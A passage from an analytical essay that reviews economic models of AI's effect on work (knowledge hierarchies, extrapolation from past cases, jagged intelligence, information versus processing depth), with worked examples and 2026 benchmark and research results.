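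AI's progress supports Erdil's criticism of the prediction-machine model. The 2019 chapter supports its central assumption by quoting a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Erdil reprints a table from a 2016 Ng article on what AI could do, and it doesn't include question answering, programming or mathematics. Under the chapter's broad definition, a language model still counts as a prediction machine because it predicts the next word. But a system that writes and tests software on its own would also count, and then the distinction between prediction and judgment no longer separates machines' work from people's. Erdil's criticism weakens the decision theory less, since a prediction is still useless to anyone who can't tell a good outcome from a bad one.

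Agrawal and colleagues have since changed their framing. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) treats AI as one of many cognitive tools that replace skill in carrying out a task. In its model, the judgment needed to spot an opportunity to start or improve something always complements these tools, but other kinds of judgment may not. Two months later, *Genius on Demand* (2025) models AI as creating new knowledge, at a cost that rises with the distance from what people already know. In that model, routine knowledge workers could lose all their work in the long run if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

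### Knowledge hierarchies

The second family goes back to a model of firms that Luis Garicano published in 2000 and extended with Esteban Rossi-Hansberg. Workers face problems whose difficulty $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge $z$ solves a problem if $z\ge x$, so $z$ is the fraction of problems that person can solve alone. Anyone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, and each request takes up a share $h$ of the colleague's time, whether or not the colleague knows the answer.

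A worker with knowledge $z$ gets stuck on a fraction $1-z$ of problems. A helper with $n$ such workers therefore spends $h\,n\,(1-z)$ of the available time answering them. Setting this equal to 1 gives the largest team one helper can serve:

$$n(z)=\frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

At $z=0.5$ and $h=0.25$, the team has 8 workers. If their helper has knowledge 0.9, the team solves 7.2 problems, while the same nine people working alone would solve 4.9 in the same time. More knowledgeable workers ask for help less often, so at $z=0.75$ one helper can serve 16. The least knowledgeable people therefore become workers and the most knowledgeable become helpers, with the best helpers matched to the best workers.

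*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents that all have the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$. Autonomous agents can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, including routine work, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. In the model, computing power is plentiful relative to people's time, so some autonomous agents work alone. Competition then sets the rent for every autonomous agent at what one produces alone, $z_{AI}$.

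If difficulty is spread evenly, $z_{AI}$ is the fraction of problems AI can solve, so it resembles a task share. But firms in a task model know beforehand which tasks to give to machines. In this model, knowledge is tacit, and nobody can tell who can solve a problem until someone has tried.

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with $h=0.5$, people's knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1, and AI at either 0.425 or 0.85. Solving it at those values gives the following wages, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

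| | Least knowledgeable person ($z=0$) | Most knowledgeable person ($z=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI at 0.425, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| AI at 0.425, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI at 0.85, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| AI at 0.85, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Before AI, everyone with knowledge below about 0.76 is a worker and everyone above it is a helper. An autonomous AI at 0.425 is "basic", meaning it knows what a worker knows. It takes over routine work, and the cutoff for being a helper falls to about 0.53. But the best helpers now supervise machines, so the remaining human workers must rely on less knowledgeable helpers, and the wage at the bottom falls by a quarter. Ide and Talamàs see something similar in investment banking, where one study found junior analysts losing contact with senior partners as AI took over junior work.

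An autonomous AI at 0.85 is "advanced", meaning it has a helper's knowledge, and it moves some people in the opposite direction, from helping back to routine work. Only people who know more than the AI, at most the top 15 per cent, go on helping. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can now get good help cheaply. At either level, people whose knowledge equals the AI's lose because they compete with a perfect substitute.

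The most knowledgeable person earns $1/h=2$ in both autonomous cases. With $h=0.5$, that person can answer two requests per unit of time, and each answer solves a problem that an AI had failed to solve. A better AI fails less often, but the person can then supervise more copies of it. This result no longer holds when $z_{AI}$ reaches 1, because the AI no longer needs help, and the most knowledgeable people then lose too. If computing power also outgrew the supply of work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be unemployed.

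When AI can only advise, spare computing power has no other use, so the advice is free and the least knowledgeable workers keep everything they produce with it. Limiting AI's autonomy in this way increases equality but reduces total output.

Ide and Talamàs use this contrast to reconcile two sets of findings. In several experiments, AI assistants helped the least skilled workers most, while a study of job advertisements found fewer entry-level office posts and more executive ones after ChatGPT appeared. They interpret the experiments as cases where AI gave advice, and the change in advertisements as a result of firms using AI as a basic co-worker. The explanation is plausible, but the theory can fit either pattern, depending on how autonomous the researcher assumes the AI is. Such evidence can test the theory only if autonomy is measured separately.

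Part of Erdil's objection doesn't apply to the model, since an economist can raise $z_{AI}$ as AI improves. But the economist still needs a starting value for $z_{AI}$.

### One scale or several

On a single scale of knowledge, anyone who can solve a harder problem can also solve every easier one. AI does not fit this ordering. A system that outscores most lawyers in an exam may still mishandle a client whom a trainee could deal with. It would count as "advanced" by the exam and "basic" by its work with the client, and the model predicts that these two kinds of AI push people in opposite directions.

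A ranking of people's knowledge can be useful even if AI has no place on it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, rank tasks from those that almost any adult can do to those that take the most training. They use a single dimension for convenience, but their model depends on the assumption that workers can do every task up to their own level and none above it. Automation, by contrast, can remove either the hard or the easy tasks in an occupation, and the effect on pay depends on which tasks are left.

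Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers took over. Accounting clerks were left mainly with problem-solving that needs training, while inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson predicted that fewer people would qualify for the first job, raising its pay, and more for the second, lowering its pay. American figures for 1980 and 2018 agree:

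| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | \$13.07 | \$18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | \$14.30 | \$12.43 |

The same pattern held across 303 occupations, with expertise measured by how rare and specialised the words in each task description are. A count of automated tasks would not have shown this pattern. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the accounting figures could also mean that computers satisfied the demand for bookkeeping. The data also mostly predate generative AI. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) applied the framework to much more powerful AI and stressed how hard it is to know which occupations will thrive.

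Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, put AI's uneven abilities into the hierarchy itself. Knowledge now has two dimensions. AI is ahead of people in one and behind in the other, and a problem may require both. AI tries each problem first and passes its failures to a person, who needs as long for each as for a fresh problem. In the simplest version, the person and the AI can't combine their partial solutions. The wage is then the chance that a person succeeds where AI has failed:

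$$w=\frac{P(\text{only the person can solve it})}{P(\text{only the person can solve it})+P(\text{neither can})}$$

In one of their numerical cases, out of every 100 problems, the AI and the person can both solve 10, only the AI can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. The person's wage is 20/60, or 0.33, slightly more than the 0.30 they would earn alone.

Suppose the AI improves in its weak dimension and learns to solve 20 of the 40 problems that neither it nor people could solve. If it also learns 9 of the 20 that only people could solve, the wage rises to 11/31, or 0.35. If it learns 11 of them, the wage falls to 9/29, or 0.31. People can gain from an AI that is catching up with them because it sends them fewer problems they can't solve. This can't happen in the single-scale model, because the more knowledgeable party can solve everything the other can.

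The gain depends on how badly people and AI combine their knowledge. If they combine it perfectly, they were already solving together every problem the AI newly solves in its weak dimension, so the wage must fall. Ide and Talamàs suspect that combining knowledge is hard at present, and quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI tools are bad at producing partial progress. But their model makes all people identical, so unlike the single-scale version, it can't show who gains and who loses. It also doesn't identify the two dimensions in real work, so an economist can't place a particular AI in the model.

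In this theory, measuring the value of human input by the gap between a person working with AI and the AI alone can mislead. In the case where the wage rises to 0.35, the gap shrinks from 20 problems in 100 to 11. Ide and Talamàs point to an experiment of this kind with more than 500 professionals and thirteen AI models. The gap narrowed because larger models did better alone, while people using them improved comparatively little. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the wage is the gap divided by the AI's failure rate, which was also falling.

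## Models of AI as extrapolating from past cases

An alternative to ranking agents by how much they know is to record which cases each has seen and ask how far those cases help with a new one. Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, used this approach to explain why large language models (LLMs) at the time did better than almost everyone at exam and interview questions but worse than most people at games and at work that takes many steps. He proposed that LLMs have seen more cases than any person but are worse at extrapolating from them to new ones. They therefore do well on common problems, where they have usually seen something close, and badly on rare ones.

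Cunningham (2026) argued in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. One of his examples is "chmess", or chess with altered rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, while a typical language model will be far better at chess. He also gave a milder version, which is easier to test: a task's rarity predicts a language model's success better than it predicts a person's.

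In this theory, a model can succeed at a rare task if the task splits into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is a common kind of question. The same reasoning suggests why long tasks are hard for AI. If each step has, say, a 2 per cent chance of being too unusual for the model, the model completes $n$ steps with probability $0.98^n$, which falls to about one half at 34 steps.

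### Questions as lists of features

In the simplest model in Cunningham's 2025 draft, questions are unrelated, and a person consults the AI whenever the AI has seen the question and the person hasn't. Neither the person nor the AI extrapolates from past questions, so Cunningham also built a version in which questions share features.

A question is now a vector $q$ of $p$ features, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Its answer is

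$$a=q'w=\sum_{k=1}^{p}q_kw_k$$

where the weights $w$ are unknown and the same for every question. Before seeing any cases, an agent believes that the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. This belief is the agent's *prior*. Each past case is a question with its exact answer, and the agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule.

Write the past questions as the rows of a matrix $Q$. Their *span* is everything one can make by scaling and adding them, and $P=Q'(QQ')^{-1}Q$ projects any vector onto that span. The past answers reveal the part of $w$ inside the span and nothing about the rest, so the agent's best guess at $w$ is $Pw$. The error on a new question is then $q'(I-P)w$, and its expected square is

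$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)^2\big]=s^2\,\lVert (I-P)q\rVert^2$$

This is $s^2$ times the squared distance from the question to the span of past questions.

In an invented example, the answer is a house's price relative to the local average, in thousands of dollars. The features are a garden, a garage and a nearby station, with $+1$ for present and $-1$ for absent. The agent has seen two sales. A house with all three features, $(1,1,1)$, sold for 70 above the average, and one with a garden and garage but no station, $(1,1,-1)$, sold for 30 above. The station's weight is therefore 20, and the weights of the garden and garage sum to 50.

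The agent has never seen a house with only a station, $(-1,-1,1)$, but it can price one exactly, at $-50+20=-30$, because every feature is the reverse of the second house's. It can't exactly price a house with a garden and a station but no garage, $(1,-1,1)$. The price is $w_1-w_2+20$, and the agent has no information about $w_1-w_2$ because both past houses had a garden and a garage. Its best guess is 20. Since $w_1$ and $w_2$ each have variance $s^2$, the expected squared error is $2s^2$.

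Four of the eight possible houses have both a garden and a garage or neither, and their prices are predicted without error. The other four have an error of $2s^2$, so the average error is $s^2$. A third sale, such as $(1,-1,-1)$, would reduce the average to zero. In general, the average error is $s^2(p-\operatorname{rank}Q)$, where $\operatorname{rank}Q$ is the number of linearly independent past questions. Experience stays valuable for longer in a domain with more underlying factors (a higher latent dimension).

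### The person, the AI or both

Let $P_H$ and $P_A$ be the projections for the person's past cases and the AI's. The AI's answer is $q'P_Aw$. Hearing it helps the person only if it is correlated with the person's own error, and that covariance is $s^2$ times

$$S_{A\to H}=q'(I-P_H)P_A\,q$$

In words, the part of the question that is new to the person must overlap with the part the AI has covered. Swapping the two agents gives $S_{H\to A}$, which is non-zero when the person's answer would improve the AI's. Cunningham adds a small cost for handing a question to the AI and a slightly larger one for consulting the AI and then adjusting its answer.

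| Can the AI improve the person's answer? | Can the person improve the AI's? | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| No ($S_{A\to H}=0$) | Yes ($S_{H\to A}\neq0$) | Person alone |
| Yes | No | AI alone |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

A person who combines the AI's guess with their own knowledge can do much better than either alone. Suppose the AI has also seen two houses, the one with everything and one with only a garden, $(1,-1,-1)$, which sold for exactly the average price. It can infer that the garden has a weight of 35 and that the garage and station weights sum to 35. For the house with a garden and a station but no garage, the person guesses 20 and the AI guesses 35, each with an expected squared error of $2s^2$. A person who hears the AI's guess can infer the garden's weight, subtract it from 50 to get 15 for the garage, and calculate the correct value, $35-15+20=40$.

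This works only because the model assumes the person knows which houses the AI has seen, though not their prices. Without that knowledge, the person couldn't tell how the AI arrived at 35. Few people know that much about a chatbot's training data.

The table also relies on the costs being tiny. With many features, each agent will usually have something to add, and the rule then recommends using both almost every time. A person facing real costs needs to know how much the error falls, which is

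$$s^2\,\frac{(S_{A\to H})^2}{q'P_A(I-P_H)P_A\,q}$$

In the example this equals $2s^2$, the whole of the person's error.

Cunningham thought the model could explain why, in 2025, people mostly used AI as an adviser and rarely let it act alone. If most questions depend partly on private facts, the AI's answer is worse than the person's, but hearing it still improves the person's answer. The model also predicts who uses chatbots and for what.

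### Only half of the hypothesis

Cunningham's hypothesis is that AI has more data than people but extrapolates worse, and his formal model includes only the difference in data. In the model, the AI and the person start from the same prior and apply Bayes' rule perfectly. If the AI has seen everything the person has and more, its span includes the person's, so its expected error can't be larger on any question, however rare. The person can have a smaller expected error only if they have seen something the AI hasn't.

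Giving the two agents different priors adds the missing half. Suppose that garages actually have no effect on prices. The person knows this, while the AI starts out believing that all three features matter equally. The person has seen only the house with everything. The AI has seen that house and the one without a station, $(1,1,-1)$, which stands here for a common question. Expected squared errors are:

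| | Common question $(1,1,-1)$ | Rare question $(1,-1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| *Same prior, all features matter* | | |
| Person, one past case | $2.67s^2$ | $2.67s^2$ |
| AI, two past cases | 0 | $2s^2$ |
| *Different priors, garages don't matter* | | |
| Person, one past case | $2s^2$ | 0 |
| AI, two past cases | 0 | $s^2$ |

With the same prior, the AI does better than the person on both questions. With different priors, it does better on the common question and worse on the rare one, as Cunningham's hypothesis requires. The person understands that a missing garage doesn't affect the price and repeats the one price they know. The AI wrongly attributes half of the garden's effect to the garage. If its prior included the fact that garages don't matter, it would make no error on either question.

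Proposition 1 in Cunningham's draft already covers priors of any shape, so the change needs little new mathematics. If the weights really vary according to a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ but an agent believes in $\Sigma_A$, then

$$\text{error}=q'(I-KQ)\,\Sigma\,(I-KQ)'q,\qquad K=\Sigma_AQ'(Q\Sigma_AQ')^{-1}$$

To use this, an economist must know each agent's prior as well as its past cases, and priors are even harder to observe. They may not be fixed either. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that language models extrapolate from priors that come from their training data. If so, a model could learn from sales in other towns that garages don't matter, and more or better training could improve its extrapolation. Whether Cunningham's second claim is true would then depend on the model.

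### Gaps between known answers

Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, put questions on a line instead of describing them by features. They wanted to study how scientists choose what to work on. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path whose change between two points has a variance equal to the distance between them. If someone knows the answers at both ends of a gap of length $X$, the variance of the error at distance $d$ from one end is

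$$\frac{d(X-d)}{X}$$

This is zero at either end and rises to $X/4$ in the middle.

In Gans's model of jagged AI, the questions an AI can answer correctly lie scattered at random along such a line, with $\lambda$ of them per unit of length. The average gap between them is $1/\lambda$, but a randomly chosen question is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the average gap around a question is $2/\lambda$. The expected squared error is a sixth of that, $1/(3\lambda)$, which is twice the figure calculated from the average gap. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across is on the long spans for 80 per cent of the way, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

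Doubling $\lambda$ halves the expected error. It also shortens the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the way on the longer ones. More data therefore improves an AI's average performance but leaves it just as uneven, which may be why improved models still surprise their users. In the vector model, by contrast, a few well-chosen cases can determine the answers to all the remaining questions. Real domains probably include both kinds of question. For example, a few worked examples can be enough to infer a rule of arithmetic, but a street's name can't be inferred from the names of other streets, however many are known.

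*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans 2025) sets a much sharper limit. It models an AI that gives perfect answers between two known points if they are close enough together, but no help beyond the last known point. Such an AI can predict the effect of a 30 mg dose from results at 10 and 50 mg, but not the effect of 100 mg. Scientists who expect others to use it may choose questions closer to what is already known. Let $\tau$ be the largest error variance at which people will still act on an answer. When research costs almost nothing, scientists without AI choose questions about $3\tau$ beyond what they know. They ignore an AI that can bridge a gap of less than $1.5\tau$. If it can bridge between $1.5\tau$ and $3\tau$, they go only as far as it can bridge. Only an AI that can bridge more than $3\tau$ leads them further out than they would go without it.

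This model assumes that AI can't extrapolate. Gans defended this assumption in 2025 by citing the prevailing view that generative AI mostly recombines existing material.

### Tests on unfamiliar problems

Earlier tests mostly supported Cunningham. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes a study that compared language models' performance on familiar tasks with their performance on variations of those tasks. The study concluded that good results on the familiar tasks overstate the models' abilities. McCoy and Zhou (2025), in *Understanding the abilities of AI systems*, found that models do much better on common variants of a task than on rare ones. Models even count letters more accurately when the answer is a common number, such as a multiple of ten.

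These results are weaker evidence than they look. People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, so the results support the hypothesis only if language models' performance drops more than people's. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that in many such studies a model can reach the right answer in several ways, which makes it hard to isolate how well it generalises by matching patterns.

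The researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks come closer to a direct comparison. The first two consist of visual puzzles. The third, launched in March 2026, puts the player in a game and leaves them to work out its rules and goal from the grid of colours and the permitted actions shown at each step. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

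A selection from ARC Prize's *Results* shows how fast the scores have moved:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
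| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July the hypothesis seemed to fit very well. GPT-5.6 had almost mastered the older puzzles but could do almost nothing in the new games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that result to the test setup. The score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, changed the harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, without retraining any model. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent, after a second, more intensive attempt at the games where it had scored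 below 80 per cent.

Much of the July failure therefore had causes other than an inability to extrapolate, though that inability may explain some of it. Telling a model to treat an unknown game as a set of rules to discover is advice about how to extrapolate. In the vector model, this advice supplies a better prior.

GPT-6 Astra needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's method of preserving its reasoning. With OpenAI's method, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline came from roughly 500 members of the public. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also required a setup that preserved its reasoning.

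This bears on extrapolation because each action reveals one more case, and neither the people nor the AI have played the game before. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this respect, even when both could finish a game. The claim that language models extrapolate worse than people is now wrong, at least for the best models and this kind of novelty.

A defender of the lookup-table theory could reply that the games are only superficially new. They use a few basic concepts and behave predictably, so they might split into common parts as the Bolivia question does. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The reply may be right, but if any success is taken to show that the task had common parts, no result could contradict the theory. Weaker models still fit the original pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5 per cent on the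 oldest puzzles and 5.8 per cent on the games, though its setup may explain part of the difference.

### Sharing knowledge and creating it

By February 2026 Cunningham had narrowed the scope of his 2025 model. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of language model. Developers traditionally trained models on human judgment, and these models share knowledge that people already have. More recently, developers have trained models on feedback from the world, for instance by rewarding a program that runs correctly or a proof that a computer accepts, and these models can create knowledge. Cunningham regards the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

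In the vector model, a knowledge-sharing AI fills its matrix $Q$ with cases that people have recorded. It can still do better than any individual by combining what different people know, as the two agents did with the price of the house. An AI with access to a reliable checker can add cases that nobody has recorded, so its span can grow beyond the combined span of everyone's cases.

Cunningham also expects the economics of the two kinds of model to differ. One query to a knowledge-sharing model reveals what an expert would think, and further queries on the same problem add little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on a single problem if many people can use the solution. New knowledge is also worth more to its owner if they keep it exclusive.

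He illustrates this with recipes for producing a single good. Suppose 100 people each have an hour of labour, the best recipe takes 2 hours per unit, and the second-best takes 4. The person with the best recipe hires everyone else, and together they produce 50 units. The others can earn only what the second-best recipe would yield, a quarter of a unit each, so the owner's profit is $(\tfrac12-\tfrac14)\times99$, or about 25 units. If an AI shares the best recipe with everyone, the profit disappears but output stays at 50, because everyone was already working with that recipe. If an AI finds a recipe that takes 1 hour, output doubles. Sharing would raise output where knowledge improves only the work of the person who has it, as when someone learns enough medicine to look after themselves.

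The note came early in the year, and by July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. At the time, the same model was failing at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. The Machina Nova newsletter *ai proved a 27 year old conjecture wrong* reports that an unreleased version of Astra then solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for about \$2,000 of computing. The results included solutions to three entries in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems and the first explicit construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object mathematicians had been asking about since 1999.

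In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since 2000, the best known running time for a method without random choices had been proportional to $m\,\alpha(m,n)$, for $n$ points and $m$ possible links. The factor $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build, but nobody had been able to remove it. The new algorithm takes time proportional to $m$ alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that the three credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest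 routes through a network, already cites their paper.

These results refute the strict lookup-table theory if "similar tasks" means tasks with known solutions, since no training data contained the answers. They also contradict Gans's assumption that AI can't move beyond the last known point, unless solving an old problem with new ideas counts as filling a gap. There is some case for counting it that way, because researchers have written about spanning trees for decades, making them one of the best-documented areas of computer science, and an unsolved problem can still be very close to past cases.

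Open problems also show a limit of the vector model. A theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so they have all the information they need before anyone proves it. In the model, calculation takes no time or effort, so an agent with enough information gives the right answer immediately. The model therefore can't explain how a problem stays open for 27 years when everyone has the facts to solve it.

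### Measuring distance before a test

The theory could forecast performance if someone could measure a task's distance from past cases before an AI attempts it. The vector model defines that distance as $\lVert(I-P)q\rVert$. Calculating it requires the training data, a list of the features that matter and, if priors differ, the AI's prior. Outsiders rarely have the training data of a leading model, and nobody has a list of features for real work.

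Obvious substitutes can be badly wrong. One is to count the features that separate a new house from the most similar one already seen. The house with a garden and a station but no garage differs from its nearest match in one feature, while the house with only a station differs from its nearest match in two. By this count the first should be easier, but the agent's error is $2s^2$ on the first and zero on the second.

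In small artificial tasks, researchers control all the training cases and can work out which new inputs a pattern-matcher could handle, for example by swapping fragments that always have the same effect. For ordinary tasks they must use proxies, such as how often a task appears in public text. Designing new problems helps, but it doesn't provide a scale for how new they are. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as combining novelty with ambiguity, planning and adaptation, so a model might fail for any of these reasons.

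Gans suggests that evaluators report performance by distance from the training data, but he doesn't provide a way to measure that distance. His companion paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes the more practical proposal that AI providers publish results by category of task, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of work. This would help firms with tasks that fit the categories, but not with tasks that fit none of them, for which a theory of extrapolation would be most useful.

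The milder version of Cunningham's hypothesis needs only a rough measure. Before anyone attempts a set of tasks, judges could rate each one for difficulty and for rarity. People and AI systems would then try them all, and researchers could fit, separately for each group $i$,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{failure})}=\alpha_i-\beta_i\,\text{difficulty}-\gamma_i\,\text{rarity}$$

The hypothesis predicts a larger $\gamma$ for AI than for people. The judges would have to rate the tasks before seeing the AI's results, because anyone who knows that the AI succeeded at a task can usually find common parts in it. The task set would also need plenty of hard common tasks and easy rare ones. Rare tasks tend to take people longer, and if rarity and difficulty always rose together, the data couldn't separate their effects.

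## Models that separate information from processing

To explain how a theorem can stay unproved when everyone knows the axioms, a model has to separate what an agent knows from how much reasoning it can do. One proposal describes an agent by its *information width*, which is how much relevant information it has available, and its *processing depth*, which is how many dependent steps of reasoning it can apply to that information. A step is dependent if it needs the result of an earlier step, so the agent can't do the two steps at the same time.

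Neither name is an established term, and the proposal has no standard formal version. Cunningham informally makes a similar split for factual questions, which require finding the relevant documented facts and then inferring the answer from them. Once people have collected all the documented facts, only new facts can raise the ceiling.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) comes closest to a formal economic model. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot. AI could turn this local knowledge into records that can be sent elsewhere, and expand the capacity to analyse them. Head office would need both, because no one person could take in all the relevant information in even a medium-sized business.

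Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a chain of cafés. Suppose coordination by head office multiplies the value of a branch manager's extra effort by $\lambda$, and a manager working alone achieves a fraction $\alpha$ of what the same effort yields with head office. If local knowledge can't be passed to head office, the managers should own their branches. Once it can, central ownership is certain to produce more if $\lambda>1+3\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$, this means coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to bring larger firms and less local autonomy. But wider access to information and greater processing capacity both favour these changes, so a trend towards larger firms would not show which of the two had increased.

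### Three random bits

A small puzzle shows why the two quantities need each other. Three bits are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is their *parity*: 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and 0 otherwise. In one step, an agent can combine two items into one. It is right this often:

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sees two bits | 50% | 50% |
| Sees all three bits | 50% | 100% |

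An agent that sees only two of the three bits does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit is as likely as not to flip the answer. An agent that sees all three but can combine only two also does no better than chance, for the same reason. If an agent has both limits, adding only the third bit or only a second step doesn't improve its accuracy, but adding both raises it by 50 points, so an economist who varied one at a time would wrongly conclude that both were useless.

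After $d$ steps, a result can depend on at most $2^d$ items, even if the agent combines many pairs at the same time. For the parity of $n$ bits, an agent that sees $w$ of them therefore has

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w=n \text{ and } 2^d\ge n\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Ten steps are enough for a thousand bits and twenty for a million. But parity is an extreme case. If the question were whether most of the three bits are 1s, an agent that saw only one bit would be right 75 per cent of the time.

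### Ranking sources of information

Width has an established counterpart in an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as another if every decision-maker does at least as well with it, whatever the decision, the payoffs and the prior beliefs. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the worse source by adding noise to the better one. Let $\sigma_A(s\mid\theta)$ be the probability that source $A$ gives signal $s$ when the true state is $\theta$. Then $A$ is at least as good as $B$ if and only if

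$$\sigma_B(t\mid\theta)=\sum_s g(t\mid s)\,\sigma_A(s\mid\theta)$$

for some probabilities $g$ that do not depend on $\theta$.

Many pairs of information sources have no ranking that holds for every decision. Suppose 50 out of 100 patients are ill. Test A is right for 80 per cent of the ill and 80 per cent of the healthy, while test B detects every illness but also flags half of the healthy. A doctor who minds all errors equally prefers A, which leads to 20 errors against 25 for B. If missing an illness is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor prefers B, which leads to 25 needless treatments, because the best policy with A is to ignore it and treat everyone, including the 50 who are healthy.

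Similarly, neither a language model that has read the medical literature nor a nurse who has just examined a patient can be ranked above the other. Counting facts would put the model far ahead, even though only the nurse can tell a doctor whether the patient's ankle is swollen.

Pooled information is easy to rank, because a source that contains everything in two others ranks at least as high as both. Benjamin Jones gives an economic reason to value pooling. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a shrinking share of it, and an AI that combines wide-ranging knowledge may overcome that limit. By Blackwell's standard, though, the AI outranks a researcher only if it has all the researcher's information, including what the researcher never wrote down.

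The ordering also assumes that decision-makers reason perfectly. It ranks seeing three bits above seeing two, although an agent that can take only one step gains nothing from the third bit.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Processing depth closely resembles circuit depth in computer science, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, regardless of how many other operations run in parallel. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits the depth of a single pass. The model can build a longer chain by writing out intermediate results and reading them back.

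Economists have mostly modeled limits on thinking in other ways. Christopher Sims's theory of *rational inattention* assumes that people can learn anything they like but face a limit or a cost on the amount of information they take in, measured in bits. The answer to the parity puzzle is a single bit, so in this theory it is no harder to learn than the value of one of the three bits. Learning whether an unproved theorem is true would also take at most one bit. The theory describes limited attention well, but it omits the work of deriving an answer.

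*Level-k* models count steps of reasoning about what other people will do. In a common experiment, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random, for an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33, and a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. If almost everyone is at level 1, a player who takes ten steps picks about 1 and loses to a player who takes two. A player's level therefore reflects beliefs about opponents as well as ability.

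Most other models of imperfect reasoning in behavioural economics describe particular ways in which people depart from rational choice, such as minding a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. These models don't provide a scale for comparing how far different agents reason, and an AI's biases may be quite different from a person's.

### More data or more thinking

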